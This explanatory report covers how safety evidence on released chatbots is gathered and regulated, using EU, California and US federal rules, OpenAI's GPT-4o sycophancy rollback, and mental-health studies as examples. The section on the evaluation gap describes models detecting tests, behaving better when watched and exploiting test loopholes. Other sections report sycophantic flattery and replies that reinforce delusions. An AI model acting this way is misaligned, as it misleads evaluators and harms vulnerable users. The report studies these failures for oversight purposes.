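# Safety evidence on generative AI after release: how it is produced, and how to fund or require it

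## What safety evidence after release means

Safety evidence after release is information about how a generative AI product behaves once the public can use it, and about what happens to its users. Generative AI products produce text, speech or images on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model and usually sells a product based on it. Developers do most of their safety testing before release. Everyday use begins after release, when people use the product for advice, work, learning or company without intending to misuse it.

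ChatGPT's handling of users in crisis is an example of a weakness that was exposed by use after release and then tested for. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. In August 2025, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. A user who mentioned suicidal intent might at first get a hotline number and then, many messages later, an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described a new set of difficult long test conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations. It also added emotional reliance, and mental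 health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. By then, ChatGPT had been on the market for almost three years.

Pre-deployment testing means safety tests run on a model or product before the public can use it. The tests are typically prompts that testers have written, generated by machine, or picked from old conversations because they are hard. Post-deployment evidence is gathered after an AI product's release and concerns its behaviour and effects. The strongest kind comes from the product's real users. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed as soon as it is in "at least partial working operation". They write that controlled tests fall short because they leave out the variety of real interactions and because a model can give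 different answers to the same prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and the real world.

A test's value depends on more than whether it is run before or after release. A researcher who tests a released chatbot with a scripted, imaginary teenager is working after release, but no real teenager takes part. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI staff ran before release using real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave, then checked the forecast against real traffic after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method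 predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts. In its worst miss, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 where real traffic showed 35.2. Even so, this pre-release test gave the best forecast, and OpenAI could build it because it held records of how people used its released models.

### The model and the product

A model is the trained program that takes in text and returns text. A product is the model plus everything the developer adds to it. These additions include the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, and memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Filters check messages and block some of them. The app adds other features, such as ChatGPT's reminders to take a break during very long sessions and its extra protections for users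 under 18.

Outside researchers mostly reach the model through an API, which lets a program send it prompts. This costs little and allows thousands of trials, but it bypasses some or all of what the product wraps around the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. A second language model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theory in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half ran through the API, and half were conducted by pasting messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. GPT-5 did worse on the website, though the gap was smaller. No fixed correction will therefore turn an API result into a product result. The sample was small (14 conversations for each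 combination of model and channel) and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but grading is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference.

Safety results can also differ between text and voice. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent four leading models the same message from a distressed person with an injury, 30 times each through the API, the text app and the voice app. Every API and text-app reply urged medical care. In the voice apps, 25 of 30 replies did so for Claude, 25 for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. None of the 120 API replies included a question about whether the user was safe, while 28 of Gemini's 30 text-app replies did. The API and the apps ran different versions of the models, which may explain part of the gap between them. Either way, finding out what users receive requires testing the product they use.

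Even a test of the real app can miss part of the product or go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next, so they did not measure the effects of memory. Those effects may matter a lot. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, reports that the model used what it knew about a user to personalize its advice without adding warnings or referrals. Developers also change products without notice. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API connection two months apart, the model's behaviour reversed completely. A finding is therefore of limited use without a date and a product version.

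### Output, behaviour and outcome

Chatbot safety involves three questions that people often conflate: what the product displays, what users then do, and whether they end up better or worse off. If a chatbot displays a crisis line's number, the user may or may not call, and the call may or may not help. A reply may do no harm even if a clinician would mark it down, and hundreds of replies that every clinician would approve may together keep a lonely person at home.

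Nearly all the figures so far concern output. In October 2025, OpenAI announced 65 to 80% fewer undesired responses, measured against its own definition of a good reply. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even output is not simple to judge. Lee and colleagues state that they measured guidance in replies, and that finding out whether anyone acts on it would take field studies with real users.

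*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar separation and adds a third layer for effects on society. In its example of misinformation, testers can establish from output alone how often a system produces false statements. Only a study of people can show whether they believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and how the app labels its content. The third layer covers whether public trust in the media suffers, which depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Research has concentrated on output. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

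### From a count to a cause

To learn whether users end up worse off, a researcher needs to know how many people were exposed to a product (the denominator) as well as how many had bad outcomes. Suppose a regulator learns that 80 users of a chatbot went to hospital in a mental health crisis last year. That is a rate of 4 per 1,000 if the chatbot had 20,000 users, but 4 per 100,000 if it had 2 million.

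Say the product has 20,000 users, who had 80 crises in total. People also have crises without chatbots, so this rate means little without a comparison group of otherwise similar people who used the product less or not at all. The regulator divides the users into 10,000 heavy users, who had 60 of the crises, and 10,000 light users, who had 20. Heavy users therefore had crises at three times the rate of light users. The regulator then checks which users had been diagnosed with depression before they first opened the app.

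| Group | Users | Crises | Crises per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, earlier depression | 5,000 | 55 | 11 |
| Heavy use, no earlier depression | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Light use, earlier depression | 1,000 | 11 | 11 |
| Light use, no earlier depression | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |

Among people with a history of depression, heavy and light users had crises at the same rate. The same was true among people without one. The threefold gap arose because half of the heavy users had a history of depression, compared with a tenth of the light users. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both how much people use a product and how they fare, creating a difference that looks like an effect of the product. Confounding can also hide a real harm if the heavy users were healthier to begin with.

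Researchers can adjust only for what somebody recorded, and it matters when the record was made. If the regulator had adjusted for depression that began after people started using the chatbot, it might have removed the harm it was studying from the results, because the chatbot could have caused that depression.

### Kinds of evidence

An incident report records a single case in which an AI product caused or nearly caused harm. Reports are good for finding harms that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point to the American database of vaccine side effects, which helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a changed dosage recommendation for boys aged 12 to 17. Reports alone can't show how often a harm occurs, because they cover only the cases that someone noticed and bothered to file. They also seldom settle whether the product was the cause.

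Usage data are the company's records of how people use a product: conversations, length of use, product version and safety warnings shown. They can supply the denominator for calculating how common a problem is among users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its chief executive had just put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which implies about 1.2 million such people a week. Both the percentage and the user count are uncertain. If automated detection wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside 15 real cases in every 10,000 people, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. As for the user count, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion a week by December 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT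 users* notes that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. A larger limit is that usage data don't record what happens to users after they close the app.

Surveys can measure things that usage logs don't record, such as loneliness, sleep or whether someone took a chatbot's advice, and they can include people who never use chatbots. Their results depend on respondents' memory and candour, and on who agrees to answer. If a single survey finds that heavy users are lonelier, it cannot show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Surveying the same people repeatedly over months helps establish the order, though other factors could still explain the link.

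Simulated users are programs that play a person in conversation with the product. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) generated 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, about half of them with an added system prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 years old. With this method, researchers can run the same dangerous scenario on every product, with and without a given safeguard, at no risk to a child. The results show how chatbots respond, but not how the conversations would affect a real teenager's life, and the simulated teenager's replies are only as realistic as the script behind them. *SAFE-Teen* also ran its conversations through APIs, so the limits of API testing apply.

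A randomized trial prevents confounding by assigning at random who gets the product, or which version they get. If the regulator in the example could assign the 20,000 people this way, each group would include about 3,000 of the 6,000 with earlier depression. If the product were harmless, each group would then have about 40 crises. Trials provide the best evidence on cause, but they are poorly suited to studying rare harms. In a trial with 1,000 participants, researchers would expect about two crises in each group, too few to support a conclusion. Researchers also can't ethically assign a chatbot they believe to be worse to people at risk of suicide. Most trials can only measure milder outcomes, such as mood, over a few weeks.

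Linked health records join a person's usage data to their medical records, with consent or under legal authority. They come closest to providing the data in the table above because they include the number of users, earlier diagnoses and later crises, and they can cover enough people to detect rare events. They miss anyone who never sees a doctor, and confounders that clinics don't record, such as a divorce, can still bias the results. Linking the records also requires a company and a health system to cooperate, and each has its own privacy obligations.

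### Who controls the evidence

Producing this evidence costs money, and much of it depends on records the developer holds. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list cost, independence, user privacy and commercial secrecy among the difficulties for governments that want such evidence. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Any arrangement for producing the evidence, whether a company grant, a public fund or a legal order, has to settle who pays, who chooses the question, who holds the data and who may publish. OpenAI filled all four roles for the 0.15% estimate, and Kirgis and colleagues observe that outside evaluators have to take company reports of this kind at face value. Different parties can fill these roles. For example, a developer can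 pay for a study whose question an independent panel has chosen, or a regulator can order a study while the company keeps the data and decides whether to publish.

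## How regulators rely on tests run by developers

Regulators learn most of what they know about an AI model's safety from documents that its developer writes. The developer decides what to test for, runs the tests or hires someone to run them, judges whether the results are good enough, and writes the report. Officials can seldom repeat the tests, which take specialist staff and access to versions of the model that the public never gets. Since 2025, the European Union, California and the White House have each changed this arrangement a little, mostly by settling what a developer has to write down and who reads it, while leaving the choice of tests to the developer.

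### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the European Commission could not demand information, recall a model or otherwise enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

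The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives the practical detail. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Before release, a developer that has signed the Code lists the serious risks its model could pose, tests for them, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must fix it in advance, so that they can't relax it as a launch date approaches.

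The developer designs its own tests, which must be "at least state-of-the-art". It must also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially or managerially, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice.

The results go into a Model Report, which the developer gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees. It must include all the relevant test results, the scoring method, the reasons for accepting the risk, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official can use the samples to check whether a reply that the developer scored as safe looks safe. But if a model misbehaved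 in 2% of a test's trials, five random samples would include a bad one only about 10% of the time. Officials can ask for more samples, but they need enough staff to read them. The experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. The public gets at most a summary, which is published only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

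Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include public mental health. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot can keep a lonely person talking all night without those capabilities, so a developer could reasonably leave that risk out. The law firm Latham & Watkins also points out that the Code covers models, not the systems built on them, although developers must monitor their models inside their own products.

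Once a model is on the market, the developer must keep gathering evidence on whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code lists possible methods, such as collecting user feedback, watching social media, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting academic studies. Developers must report serious incidents and, in most cases, update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access doesn't include usage data, so an evaluator can test how the model answers a suicidal prompt but can't find out how many users send one or what happens to them next.

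### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each company to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that none took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security-related details.

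The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost everything that happens in everyday use. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the definition would not cover them, because each death would be a separate incident.

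The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach". The bill bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone has to find out that a statement is false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Even with perfect enforcement, a developer could comply by running a weak test that its own framework allows and reporting the result honestly. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they don't have to study how their products affect users.

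### The White House Accord and testing by agreement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The risks named are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The monitoring also covers "alignment", roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A company could stretch that to include how a chatbot treats a distressed user, but it doesn't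 have to. An auditor may also assess only whether the company's existing controls work, and not whether any are missing.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to possible later laws. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would set up its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

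Government institutes offer an alternative, because their staff can choose the tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked this way since 2024, when it had a different name and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 widened the practice. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump cancelled the signing of the earlier version because, Fortune (2026) reported, he did not want to risk the American lead over China.

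The scheme is voluntary, and early access for those partners is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Its working rules were also confidential. In a letter of 9 September published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of groups urged the president to release them. Unless he does, outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what they do when a model performs badly. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce either. The experts behind the EU Code praised it for hiring specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials with that expertise can ask questions that a developer would not, but only while the developer gives them access voluntarily.

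### The evaluation gap

All of these arrangements rely on tests from before release, so they are subject to the "evaluation gap" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The gap exists partly because tests cover far fewer conversations than real use does. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation out of every 100,000. A test with 10,000 conversations would most likely find no failures, while a product with 500 million conversations a week would produce about 5,000 a week. Even a perfectly realistic test could therefore miss the problem, and most tests are less realistic because the people who write them can only include situations they have thought of.

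A newer difficulty is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Test prompts are often recognisable because the scenario is too tidy, the company is fictional, or the opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because they will only estimate that 0.2% more precisely. Models can also exploit loopholes in a test and score well without doing what the test was supposed to measure.

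Under the EU Code, signatories must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Outside evaluators also get to see the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which may show that a model suspects it is being tested. Testers can also replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, which should remove many of the clues that it is a test. This is a better test, but it makes regulators more dependent on the developer because only the developer has the conversations.

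### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented failure of tests before release, and it did not involve a deceptive model. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

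The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, staff added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

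OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model, including an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check before launch | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
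| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but they did not name it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

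The A/B test was misleading because it relied on users' approval, as did the new training score. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on the test, and the more it flattered them, the better its results would look. OpenAI chose to trust these results over the unease of a few testers, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early data over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

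OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also admitted that it had expected the update to be a subtle change and so had not announced it in advance.

The EU duties and SB 53 came too late to apply to OpenAI's update, and they would probably have made little difference. Under the Code, a developer must revise its Model Report before releasing a change that materially undermines its case that the systemic risks are acceptable. Accidental flattery is hard to fit into any of the four specified risks, since even "harmful manipulation" refers to strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour. If the update counted as a substantial modification under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its work on catastrophic risk, but the summary could have been accurate without mentioning sycophancy.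 An auditor hired under the accord might only have confirmed that every existing control worked. Government testers could have caught the problem if they had looked for it, but the American scheme gives them no particular reason to look.

### The case for relying on developers

Developers still have advantages that no regulator can match at present. OpenAI could trace the flattery to its training scores, which an outsider with only ChatGPT's replies could not have done. It also acted quickly, changing the system prompt three days after the rollout began, and it had fully removed the update about two days later. The EU Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If officials had taken their full 30 days to review each one, the reviews would have added up to five months, and such a rule would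 delay fixes as well as flawed updates.

But OpenAI responded quickly because it was watching real users, after the tests had failed to protect them. Its speed supports leaving developers in charge of emergency repairs much more strongly than it supports accepting their safety claims before a launch.

The strongest argument for testing by developers is that it can stop a harm before anyone is exposed to it. The April episode doesn't show how often that happens. It became public because the tests failed, but the public usually doesn't hear about a test that keeps a bad model off the market. To judge the whole system, an outsider would need to know how many launches OpenAI's tests have delayed or blocked, and the post-mortem doesn't include that number. Tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons may well work much better than the tests that missed the flattery. Developers have worked on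 the bioweapons tests for longer, and OpenAI says its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust.

The OpenAI case most weakens the argument that regulators should rely on developers because of their expertise. OpenAI had experienced testers, and some of them sensed the problem, but nobody had the authority to insist on a test that the company had not chosen, or to give the testers' doubts more weight than users' approval. More technical skill would not have given anyone that authority. An official reading a report on the update would have seen good scores and a successful trial, and would have learned of the doubts only if OpenAI had decided to include them. It therefore makes sense for developers to keep running most of the tests, but not for them alone to decide which failures are worth testing for.

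The post-mortem also covers only the model's behaviour, with no estimate of how many people received a reply that fed their anger or encouraged a rash decision, or of what they did next. OpenAI had the conversations from those days and could have estimated the number of such replies. To learn what the users did next, someone would have had to ask them, and none of the rules described here clearly requires a developer to do that.

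## What studies of everyday use have found

Researchers know much more about chatbots' replies than about what happens to the people who read them. The evidence on replies is fairly encouraging, because recent models respond to an obvious crisis far better than earlier ones did. As for the effects on people, OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of distress, experiments have shown that flattery changes what people intend to do, and Danish psychiatric notes describe 38 patients whom a chatbot appears to have harmed. A regulator cannot determine from these studies whether chatbot users come to serious harm more often than similar people who don't use one, or by how much.

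### Scripted questions and simulated crises

The simplest studies give models written questions and have experts grade the answers. In one, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a team led by Rachel Draelos put 222 questions of the kind patients ask to four models, and 16 physicians graded the 888 answers. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The share of answers with any problem, unsafe or not, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. These figures cover only the models' answers, not their effects on patients.

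Tests with simulated users come closer to a conversation. The largest independent test of this kind on mental health comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Clinicians understand well how half of these behaviours affect a person in crisis. The effects of the other half, which include helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear.

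The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users towards human support more often. If the simulations are realistic, the worst of the newest models would reinforce a delusional user's beliefs about 18 times as often as the best.

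Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write a story about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that replies increasingly mix good and bad behaviour, so a model may urge someone to seek support and also supply the material they asked for. A test that checked only for a hotline number would pass such a reply.

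Transluce had unusual help in making its simulated users realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave it anonymized patterns of how people talk about mental health, but not the conversations themselves. Even so, the rates apply to hard cases that Transluce chose, so they don't estimate how often a real person in crisis gets a bad reply. The conversations were also fairly short, at about 20 messages each, with more than a million messages across some 50,000 conversations.

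*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A person can also deteriorate without receiving a single unsafe reply, by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from other people. Clinicians cannot reliably infer someone's mental state from a transcript, because two people may write much the same thing while one is calm and the other is in danger. The patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

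Morrin also questions what counts as a good result. Many safety tests give credit to a model that refuses to continue once suicide comes up. But in psychotherapy, a premature or imposed ending is associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines, an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery. This analogy doesn't prove that chatbot refusals do harm, but someone would have to study people after a refusal before calling it safe.

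Transluce also compared the API with the consumer apps, using special access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind granted under written agreements. It found that, apart from the banners with crisis resources that the apps display, models were not generally safer in the apps. This seems to conflict with the fortyfold gap in referrals that Kirgis and colleagues measured. But that gap was for GPT-4o, which Transluce could test only through the API because ChatGPT no longer offers it. If GPT-4o behaved better in the app, as Kirgis and colleagues found, then Transluce's figures overstate how much real users' experience has improved.

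### A before-and-after test with teenage accounts

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for children, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran the same prompts again after the launch and published the comparison in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*. The testers were adults posing as teenagers, but they used the real product with memory switched on.

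The institute had 390 mental health prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service.

| Content of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
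| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, refers to the 26% of replies after the launch that offered no resource. Before the launch, the figure was already 23%. The difference is about six replies and could easily be chance, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on another day. The number of replies with a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Much of that drop came from a few subjects. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of those replies offered some resource in both periods.

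Counting hotlines also misses part of what changed. The institute's clinicians judged much of the content after the launch to be sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. But before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts had included a question, often to check whether the user was safe at that moment, and afterwards only 13% did. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD where the experts thought none was needed. A model could raise its referral rate by adding crisis resources to every reply, but teenagers might then stop reading them.

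The comparison also doesn't show that teen mode caused the changes. OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. The institute didn't calculate how much its graders agreed with one another.

The most worrying failure was in alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In longer tests, which lasted weeks, the institute received four alerts in all, one of them three days after the first message that should have prompted it. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the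 delay explains only part of the failure.

OpenAI also disputed the findings on referrals, saying its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the institute measured replies to 201 chosen prompts, while OpenAI counted what it displayed across real traffic. OpenAI's count could rise simply because more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them were in distress. Settling the matter would require knowing how many teenage conversations warranted a hotline and what share of those got one, which only OpenAI can work out.

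The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute is funded by philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and states that the institute keeps full editorial control. But the institute published its prompts, scores and limitations, so readers can check the assessment's headline against its data, which they can't do with OpenAI's reply.

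### What company records show

Usage data describe real users rather than imagined ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports two other estimates that OpenAI released that month. About 560,000 people, or 0.07% of users, showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

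To produce such figures, OpenAI first writes a taxonomy that defines what counts as a sign of each condition. It then uses automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect those signs in conversations. The company can report the result as a share of users or as a share of messages, and the two figures look very different. The Star (2025) gives the message figures for suicidal intent and emotional reliance, and epocrates, a medical news and reference service, gives the message figure for psychosis and mania.

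| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the classifier flags one of the 100 messages a person sends in a week, that person counts as a flagged user in the first column, but only 1% of their messages count as flagged in the second. The share of users is the better guide to how many people may need help. A company could make the problem look smaller by quoting the share of messages instead, which for psychosis and mania is one-seventh of the share of users.

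The weekly figures also don't show whether the same people are counted each week. Suppose 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal intent every week for a year. They could be the same 1.2 million people, or more than 60 million people who each have one such week. People in the first group would need sustained care, while those in the second would need a good reply during a single crisis. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time.

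The analysis that epocrates describes covered 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations and found that the mental health share depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined it. The share was 0.21% under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. That figure is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared directly with either column above. People whose chats are public may also differ from other users, particularly in how much they confide.

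These estimates are easy to confuse with the test scores OpenAI published at the same time. OpenAI built its emotional reliance and mental health tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a broader, public set of test conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Scores on it will show whether replies in those conversations improve, but not how many users are in distress.

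Anthropic has tried letting outsiders put their own questions to its usage data. It describes a system that sorts conversations into clusters and returns only a description and a count for each cluster. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

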